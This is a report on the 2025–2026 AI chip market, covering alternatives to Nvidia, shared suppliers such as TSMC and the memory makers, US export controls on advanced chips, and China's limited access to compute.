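Amazon's Trainium is the second-largest chip programme among the hyperscalers, though in late 2025 it supplied less than a quarter as much compute as Google's. Its best-known user is Anthropic, which gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google. IEEE ComSoc cites analysts who think Amazon is ahead of Microsoft in selling its chips to outside customers, but in practice Amazon has rented them out. Epoch AI's ownership estimates assign every Trainium chip to Amazon.

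AMD, by contrast, has always sold its AI chips to other companies. In late 2025 it shipped about as much compute as Amazon. Epoch AI attributes most sales of AMD's Instinct chips to Meta and Microsoft, but is less sure about 2025 because its evidence dates from 2024. AMD's newest chip, the MI450, comes in racks called Helios. According to IEEE ComSoc, Oracle planned an initial 50,000 of the chips, with the first racks due in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta planned to deploy a gigawatt in the second half of that year. At 2,000 watts per chip, a gigawatt is about 500,000 chips, so these two customers could take a large part of AMD's output.

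Several of AMD's and Nvidia's biggest customers are also designing chips:

- Microsoft introduced the Maia 200, an inference chip, in January 2026. It runs OpenAI's models, among others, and Anthropic has reportedly discussed renting Maia chips.
- Meta announced four generations of its MTIA chip in March 2026. The first entered production in the middle of the year, and the most powerful is due in late 2027.
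- OpenAI is working with Broadcom on an inference chip planned for the second half of 2026.

Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's and Meta's chips out of its estimates because the two companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon. For now, these chips matter to other countries mainly because Microsoft and Meta may install them in place of chips they would otherwise order from Nvidia or AMD.

It is hard to tell which vendor gives the most for the money. Kurian told investors in September that Google offered 2.7 times better "price performance" for training and 80% better for inference, and that this set it apart from other providers. But in April, Alphabet had used the same 80% figure for the TPU 8i's advantage over Google's previous generation, so the inference figure, at least, is probably not a comparison with Nvidia. The claim that Maia 200 performs 30% better per dollar is also Microsoft's own.

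H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, so they can't fully show how these chips compare with Nvidia's. The best independent evidence is which chips large customers spend their own money on. Anthropic and Meta have chosen TPUs for serious work, while Google and Amazon keep buying from Nvidia. That suggests the alternatives are good enough to compete but do not beat Nvidia at everything.

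Google can undercut Nvidia by accepting a lower margin. Morgan Stanley assumes Google will sell TPU systems at a 30% gross margin, which means a buyer would pay $1.43 for every dollar of production cost. At Nvidia's 75% margin, the buyer pays $4. Google's costs include Broadcom's profit, so the actual price gap is narrower, but a large customer can still use a TPU quote to bargain with Nvidia.

### What a buyer in a middle-income country could get

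Suppose a national research centre in a middle-income country wants 2,000 H100-equivalents for four years. It has $100 million and 4 megawatts of power, and US export law allows it to buy the chips. At $25,000 each, 2,000 H100s would cost $50 million, leaving half the budget for servers, electricity and staff. Renting them at October's index price of $2.74 an hour would cost $48 million a year and use up the budget in about two years, so the centre would much rather buy.

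| Chip | Could the centre buy it? | Could it rent it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Yes | Yes | Larger customers ahead in the queue |
| AMD Instinct | Yes | Yes | Software work, and large orders for the newest chips |
| Google TPU | Unlikely | Yes | Google chooses who may own its hardware |
| Amazon Trainium | No | Yes | Amazon keeps the chips in its own data centres |
| Microsoft Maia | No | Perhaps | Microsoft is only starting to court outside customers |
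| Meta MTIA, OpenAI's chip | No | No | The developers want them for their own models |

AMD is the only realistic alternative if the centre insists on owning its chips. The centre would need about 1,500 MI300Xs, less than 1% of what AMD shipped in the last quarter of 2025, so the order would not strain AMD's supply. The centre would probably get an older model than Oracle or Meta get, and would need a few engineers who know AMD's software. That is manageable if it mostly runs popular open-weight models, but the savings from choosing AMD could disappear if its researchers have years of CUDA code.

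About 870 TPUv7s would do the same job, but Google has little reason to sell to such a small customer. The order would be less than a thousandth of Anthropic's million chips, and Google would have to support a new site in a new country. The centre could instead rent TPUs from Google, and from Oracle in 2027 if Oracle offers them in a region the centre can use. Crux is a poor prospect while Meta is negotiating for three quarters of its capacity.

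The centre could not rent Meta's or OpenAI's chips, so it could not train its own model on them. It could pay OpenAI for answers from models that run on OpenAI's chips.

The growth of alternatives has given this buyer several more places to rent and, at best, one more company to buy from. It may also shorten the wait for Nvidia chips. If Meta leases some 190,000 TPUs from Crux, it may order fewer Nvidia chips, which would leave more for other buyers. But TPUs and Nvidia chips depend on many of the same factories and memory suppliers. While those are at capacity, making an extra TPU can mean making one less Nvidia chip, so a new vendor affects who sells compute more than how much is available.

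### More vendors under the same export law

If the US government refuses the centre a licence for H100s, going to another vendor in the table would not help. US export rules rate a chip by its performance, whoever designed it, and both the MI300X and the TPUv7 have a higher TPP than the H100, so any performance limit that blocks the H100 also blocks them. The rules also cover American chips made in Taiwan.

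AMD and Nvidia compete for the same customers, and both had to offer China a less capable chip because of US export controls. Epoch AI notes that AMD designed the MI308X, a version of its AI chip, to fit within those controls, just as Nvidia did with the H20.

Customers who rent chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle still depend on the US government, because all four companies are American. A single order can bar them all from serving a customer.

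The supply of AI chips is much more concentrated by country than by vendor. On the concentration index used in antitrust cases, where a monopoly scores 10,000, the five vendors that Epoch AI tracks scored about 4,800 in the fourth quarter of 2025. Because one government can block sales by all four American companies, they can also be counted as a single source with a 97% share, which raises the index to about 9,400.

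Google's move into selling hardware has opposite effects on the two measures. The index for merchant chips alone was about 8,000 in that quarter. If Google had put all its TPUs on the same market, the index would have fallen to about 5,300, a real gain in competition. But the index grouped by government would have risen from about 9,200 to 9,400, because all the additional chips would have been American.

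A country with good access to American chips should therefore welcome Google as a seller, because it gains bargaining power and some protection if Nvidia delays its orders or imposes conditions it dislikes. Google's entry does almost nothing for a country that fears a refusal from Washington, which needs a vendor that can sell without American permission. Huawei is the only one of the five that can, and it shipped 3% of the compute in that quarter.

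## TSMC, the memory makers and ASML: the suppliers that all chip designers share

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon compete for customers, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the AI chips of all four. The four companies also buy their fastest memory from the same three suppliers, and TSMC prints the finest layers of their chips with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. These suppliers determine how many AI chips the world gets each year. They all rely on American technology, which is why US law can apply to chips made in Taiwan.

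### How a design becomes a server

Nvidia's engineers laid out the H100's 80 billion transistors with chip-design software. The finished design goes to TSMC as a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip.

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's patterns onto a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which ASML's machines produce by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, at an average price of nearly €190 million. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, do not make EUV machines.

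TSMC prints, etches and coats each wafer layer by layer, which takes about three months. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about 60, some of which are faulty.

The processor also needs very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking eight or more memory chips and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires.

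The next step is advanced packaging. TSMC mounts the processor and the HBM side by side on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. Intel sells a rival process, EMIB, and specialists such as the American company Amkor do part of the packaging. Finally, an assembler such as Foxconn builds the packaged chips into servers.

| Step | Companies able to do it for leading AI chips | Share | Home country |
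|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | About three quarters of the market together (2024) | US, Germany |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips (2026) | Taiwan, South Korea, US |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue (second quarter of 2026) | South Korea, US |
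| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel, a few specialists | TSMC does most of it | Mainly Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Foxconn about 40%, by its own estimate (2025) | Mainly Taiwan |

The HBM shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and add up to 101% because of rounding. They give a concentration index of about 3,900, compared with 4,800 for AI chips.

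The ranking of the HBM makers can change quickly. SK Hynix had 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter, but the investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export data that Samsung overtook it in the third, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Which of them leads makes little difference to a foreign government worried about access, because both are South Korean and subject to the same US controls.

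### Why new suppliers take years to arrive

TSMC originally budgeted $65 billion for its first three plants in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. It announced the first in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, four and a half years later. Even in Taiwan, a new plant usually takes TSMC about two years.

A company with a finished plant then has to learn to make chips that work. If a wafer costs $18,000 to process and holds 60 chips, each good chip costs $375 when 80% of them work and $750 when only 40% do. At the lower rate, the plant also produces half as many good chips. Plants improve with practice, but customers prefer to place large orders with a plant that already has good results. Samsung and Intel both own EUV machines but still make few of the leading AI chips.

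SK Hynix, though an experienced supplier, also had trouble with the data signals in HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and customers took longer to approve it. The research firm TrendForce said in June that this had pushed full production back to the third quarter, 권 reports.

Packaging capacity can grow faster because it needs simpler equipment. Even so, delivery of the machines took at least seven to nine months in mid-2026, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

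### What ran short in 2026

A finished AI chip needs a processor, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. In 2026 all three were scarce. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, TSMC was also short of capacity for its two most advanced manufacturing processes, 3 nm and 2 nm, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Nvidia and Apple held most of the advanced capacity, and Amazon had recently obtained more 3 nm production for its own chips.

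Prices moved furthest in memory, though it is hard to say which shortage mattered most. TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% increase for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier, and 80% of that revenue was operating profit, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the memory used in HBM and in ordinary computers, rose 24.5% in the third quarter to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

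Most of that money came from memory other than HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix had about $128 billion in DRAM revenue in the third quarter, based on TrendForce figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Bernstein's HBM estimates for the two add up to $16 billion, about an eighth of the total. AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary memory, and its price has risen so much that a manufacturer can do well by making less HBM and more ordinary memory. SK Hynix moved some HBM capacity to ordinary memory when HBM4 was late.

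The largest customers protected themselves with contracts. 박 reports that SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers and that about half of all DRAM purchases now come with a price ceiling. Manufacturers can raise prices freely only for customers without a ceiling.

TrendForce expects price rises to slow in the fourth quarter, to 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM. Expansion plans suggest that the packaging shortage will ease somewhat in 2027 and 2028. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of Taiwanese reporting, puts TSMC's packaging capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. In July, people in the industry were talking of at least 200,000 a month in 2027.

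Going from 130,000 to 200,000 is a 54% increase, but the compute that vendors sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. To sustain that growth, each packaged wafer would have to provide about 60% more compute than the year before. New generations of chips could deliver that, but they would leave little extra capacity to clear the backlog. AsiaAI.FYI expects packaging to remain a bottleneck until at least 2028. The fall in long-term rental prices in late November 2026 is the main sign that the shortage could end sooner.

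### Small and late buyers

A ministry that orders a few thousand chips is at the end of two queues. TSMC and the memory makers divide their output among chip designers, and each designer then divides its chips among customers. The companies at the front of these queues, such as Nvidia, signed multi-year contracts or paid in advance.

In early 2024, even companies with budgets of billions of dollars were already waiting months or years for large chip orders, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024).

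A country that designs its own chip to avoid the queue for Nvidia's would still have to wait for manufacturing capacity. At 60 chips per wafer and an 80% yield, 100,000 chips the size of an H100 would take about 2,100 wafers, a tiny order for TSMC. But the designer would also have to reserve HBM and packaging, and couldn't finish the chips without all three. Chen (2026) reported in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that by July some designers already had customers' orders but no capacity to fill them.

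*TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's packaging capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. AMD sells to outside buyers, but the extra capacity may not help them much. Demand for the processors that AI agents use is driving the shift, so some of the capacity may go to ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

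The shortage also makes export licensing riskier for buyers. While a customer waits four months for a licence, the seller may promise the chips to somebody else.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The US government controls many foreign-made goods through its foreign direct product rules. These apply to certain products made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment was made with them. Every advanced chip plant outside China meets the equipment condition because it uses etching, coating or inspection machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

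The US foreign direct product rules cover only some of what a foreign plant makes. Each rule applies to a particular combination of product, destination, user or use, as BIS, the US export control office, explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS introduced the rule for advanced AI chips in October 2022.

Suppose a French company designs a chip as powerful as the H100, TSMC makes it, and the French company wants to ship it from Taiwan to a Malaysian customer. Since November 2026 that shipment has needed a US licence, even though no American company is involved and the chip never enters the United States. If the chip went to a French customer for its own use, US law would still cover it but would not normally require a licence. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),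 a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach but repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to HBM, so they also applied to the South Korean memory makers. It also claimed control over some foreign chipmaking machines merely because they contain a chip that cannot be made without American technology. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own export controls. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China.

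Foreign companies comply with American export controls because they could lose a lot of business and supplies if they didn't. TSMC, for example, earns most of its revenue from American customers and could not run its plants for long without American parts and software.

### What foundries have to check

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know what a chip is for. A customer can understate a chip's performance, or order several modest chips and have another company combine them into a powerful one. In its January 2025 rule on foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, BIS noted that contracts can forbid a foundry from studying the customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

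BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry must assume that any processor or other logic chip made with a 16 nm or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip. The original rule offered three ways to overcome that assumption:

- The designer is on a list of approved companies or temporarily counts as authorised. The first list had 33 names, most of them American. Authorised designers come from Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the US and agree to quarterly reports on their orders.
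- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and certifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and certifies the same thing.

For a chip without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The count covers everything in the finished package, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large chip into pieces. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the area of each piece of silicon by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million, so the 30 billion limit corresponds to about 330 square millimetres, or 40% of the area of an H100.

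In April 2026, BIS extended the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026. Later applicants count as authorised for only 180 days.

The November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count options for designers based in, or owned from, China, Russia and other countries of concern, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to ETNews's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), a Korean trade report. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. But a legitimate Malaysian company designing a small 12 nm chip for factory machines can no longer clear the chip by having TSMC count its transistors, and must instead get approved status, or a licence where one applies.

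TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips that do not use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC must also look more closely at customers' parent companies, shareholders and shipping routes.

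The halted orders will probably do little to ease shortages for other buyers. Some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process, but the reported shortages are in 3 nm and 2 nm production.

### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that controlling compute is one of the more practical ways to govern AI. Developers need a lot of it to train and run the most capable models, and the amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. They say compute is also easier to control than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Events since 2024 support some of these claims better than others.

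**Detectability.** A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it covers several football fields and uses as much electricity as a town. The largest sites are even harder to hide in 2026 because they have grown so much. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a satellite image does not show what the computers are doing, and that developers might learn to spread training across many smaller sites. The November 2026 rule already treats linked data centres as one, and it applies when Chinese customers rent more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Based on the power figures in the 2024 paper, servers for that many chips draw about a megawatt, which would be easy to miss from outside. Smuggled chips are even harder to spot, and BIS admitted in 2025 that its controls had not entirely stopped them from reaching China.

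Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, whereas a published algorithm or a downloaded model is almost impossible to take back. Cloud companies have always had this power, but US law did not make them use it against Chinese customers. BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and it held that view until November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). To exclude a customer, a provider also has to know who that customer really is.

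Finished chips are easy to count, and their speed is easy to measure. Predicting what a chip will be able to do from its design is harder, so BIS resorted to counting transistors. That measure is crude, because a large networking chip can exceed the limit without being useful for AI. Compute is also only a rough guide to how capable or dangerous a model is, and better algorithms make any fixed threshold out of date.

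Supplier concentration has held up best. When TSMC halted the Chinese orders in November 2026, customers had almost no alternatives, because Samsung also suspended some shipments and Intel is an American company. The shortage is encouraging designers to try other packaging suppliers, but most of these are also in the US, Taiwan or South Korea, so switching does little to weaken US control. The US does need the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to cooperate, and each of those countries has companies that lose sales because of the controls.

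Critics argue that export controls destroy the supplier concentration they depend on by giving China a reason to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues cite the 7 nm chip in a 2023 Huawei phone as a reason for this worry. Others correctly reply that China had been pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022, but the controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia.

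Another objection is that compute controls favour the already powerful. A licensing system could protect large companies from competition, and the few rich countries that control the supply chain would decide for everyone else. The foundry rules are a small example. Nvidia, Google and AMD were on the approved list from the start, while a new designer in Brazil or Malaysia has to persuade a committee of US officials that it can be trusted.

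## China: the buyer under the tightest limits

Chinese companies could pay for far more AI chips than they get. The US government has barred them from buying the best ones since October 2022, and since 2025 their own government has also discouraged or limited imports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That was less than any of the top US hyperscalers, and the share had been falling.

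### The thresholds and the chips Nvidia designed around them

The first rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2022, created a new legal category for high-performance chips. It also set a "presumption of denial" for exports to China, so BIS refuses a licence unless there is an exceptional reason to grant it. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to monitor its population.

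A chip fell into the category if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links that carried exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Because the export limits covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to change only one. It reduced the speed of the A100's chip-to-chip links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800, then did the same with the H100 to make the H800. Both still did arithmetic at full speed. Slow links mainly hurt training, and good programmers can hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while they wait for data.

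BIS dropped the link test a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Any data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. To stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, BIS also added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The H100's density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19. The 2023 rule added chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 to the strictest category. A lower category covered chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The rule also required licences for exports to many more countries, and it extended the presumption of denial to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent company.

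Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but reads its memory faster, at 4 trillion bytes a second, so it is poor for training but rather good for inference.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Links (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Presumption of denial from October 2022 |
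| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Presumption of denial from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then only with a licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Presumption of denial |

In April 2025, during a trade dispute with China, the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia's sales to China then stopped for a time (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026), and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and components it could no longer use. The administration changed its mind in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it.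 They had become the main obstacle to sales, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

### The January 2026 rule and its conditions

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

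The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, comfortably below both limits. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above its figures. The B200 exceeds both limits. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States already when BIS published the rule.

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to meet a long list of conditions. The main ones are:

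- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau must be no more than half of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, must screen its own customers, and must disclose any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
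- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment in the United States and confirm the chip's specifications.

Shipments of each product to China are capped at half the total shipped to US customers since that product went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The allowance grows only while Americans keep buying the same product, and most large buyers have moved on to newer generations. The cap also prevents Nvidia from using this route for another chip designed only for China, like the H20, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero.

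A strict reading of the condition on factory capacity would have blocked almost every sale in 2026, because advanced packaging and memory were scarce. BIS issued licences anyway. It may have reasoned that the H200 uses an older manufacturing process than the chips American customers were waiting for, although both need packaging and HBM.

Because of the testing condition, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This route also let the US government collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government probably taxed the chips as imports because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

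The easing applied only to chips shipped directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from third countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. ByteDance could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for the same chips in Malaysia.

### Proposals in Congress to put American buyers first

The condition about American orders resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill that Congress had just declined to pass. It would require chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, arguing that sales to China were not depriving any American customer of chips, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

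The January rule achieves part of the bill's aim but is weaker. The bill would let an American company that wanted the chips claim them, while the rule requires the exporter to certify that no American company is waiting for them. BIS decides whether to accept that certification, and a later administration can remove the condition without Congress's approval. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

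The bill would change little directly for most other countries, since it applies only to arms-embargoed destinations. It would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but it would not change the priority of buyers elsewhere, such as a ministry in Brazil or a university in Poland.

### What reached China in 2026

Almost no H200s reached China in the first half of the year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports of the chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The agency had issued licences, and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that BIS was extending them to more buyers.

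The limit on purchases came from Beijing. In early July it told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be under 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while continuing to pursue self-sufficiency.

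By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China. The US government had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, and told them they could ship those chips to Hong Kong.

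Hong Kong suited both governments' rules. US export law treats it as part of China, so the easier licensing policy applied there, while Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that Hong Kong cannot supply enough electricity for the chips, so a company with a US licence, Chinese approval and enough money could still be unable to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads.

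Nvidia's accounts show that sales picked up after that. Kress, the interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H100's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, or fewer if Nvidia charged more. The reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent account for about 20,000. The rest may have gone to Hong Kong or to other companies that Beijing approved later, but public reports do not show which.

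Even 96,000 chips would add only about a tenth to what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The sales were 2% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter. In late 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and the other restricted countries usually provided 20% to 25%. A fifth of the October 2026 quarter's data centre revenue would have been $21.5 billion, nine times the actual sales.

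Kress then announced, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China and had no plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier. The day before the announcement, BIS had issued its new rule on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

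This is why Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no data centre compute revenue from China. The halt was explicit in November, but the forecast alone would have been weak evidence of it. Nvidia's August forecast also left out China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026), and the company went on to sell $2.4 billion there.

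Stopping cost Nvidia little. Kress had said in August that supply would limit sales until at least the fiscal year ending in January 2028, so the company could expect to sell most of what it made to other customers. The halt could end as suddenly as it began, but for now a Chinese company that wants an H200 needs two governments to approve the sale and Nvidia to resume selling.

### China's share of compute, with and without smuggled chips

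Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that mainland Chinese customers bought openly. It leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. In October, Epoch AI used customs data to derive a figure of about 10%, which is based on where chips ended up rather than who owns them. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that 5% is somewhat low.

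Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers infer the volume from prosecutions, sellers' documents, and chips that left a factory but never appeared in a known data centre. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median is only a rough guide.

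In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and other evidence that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $25,000 to $60,000 a chip, that would be 17,000 to 40,000 chips. The $1 billion is a minimum because it covers only the sales the reporters could trace. Epoch AI mentions several reports of shipments in 2025 worth billions of dollars, or at least tens of thousands of chips.

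Smuggling's effect on China's share is easier to bound than the number of chips smuggled. If smugglers delivered 140,000 H100-equivalents in each of 2024 and 2025, Chinese companies would have owned about 1.3 million at the end of 2025, or 6.4% of the world total. At 300,000 a year, the share would be about 8%, roughly a third of Google's. Smuggling on that scale would matter a great deal to the laboratories that got the chips, but China would still be far behind the United States.

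### Strong models from a small share of compute

Even so, the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only months behind the best closed ones. The controls have failed if they were meant to keep Chinese developers years behind.

One explanation is that training a single model takes a small part of a country's compute. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s. All the compute that Chinese companies owned a year later could have done the same work in about three hours, and a run a hundred times larger in 12 days. Even a country with 5% of the world's compute can therefore train a few very good models if the chips are connected to one another and held by companies that can train such models.

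A national shortage does more to limit how many experiments researchers can try and how many people can use the finished model. Chinese developers also complain most about these limits. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments for its API in February 2025 because it was short of servers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

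Tencent also said in November 2025 that it would invest less that year than planned because of the limited supply of AI chips. This suggests that chip supply, rather than a lack of money, held back its spending.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

Some of this would have happened without export controls, since American developers also limit how much customers can use their models and say they want more chips than they can get. What Chinese companies and officials did when the controls loosened is better evidence that the controls still mattered. The companies asked for more than 400,000 H200s, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's newest, and Beijing let some in even though it wanted to favour domestic suppliers. Neither would have had much reason to do so if the controls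 no longer had much effect.

### Whether the controls backfire

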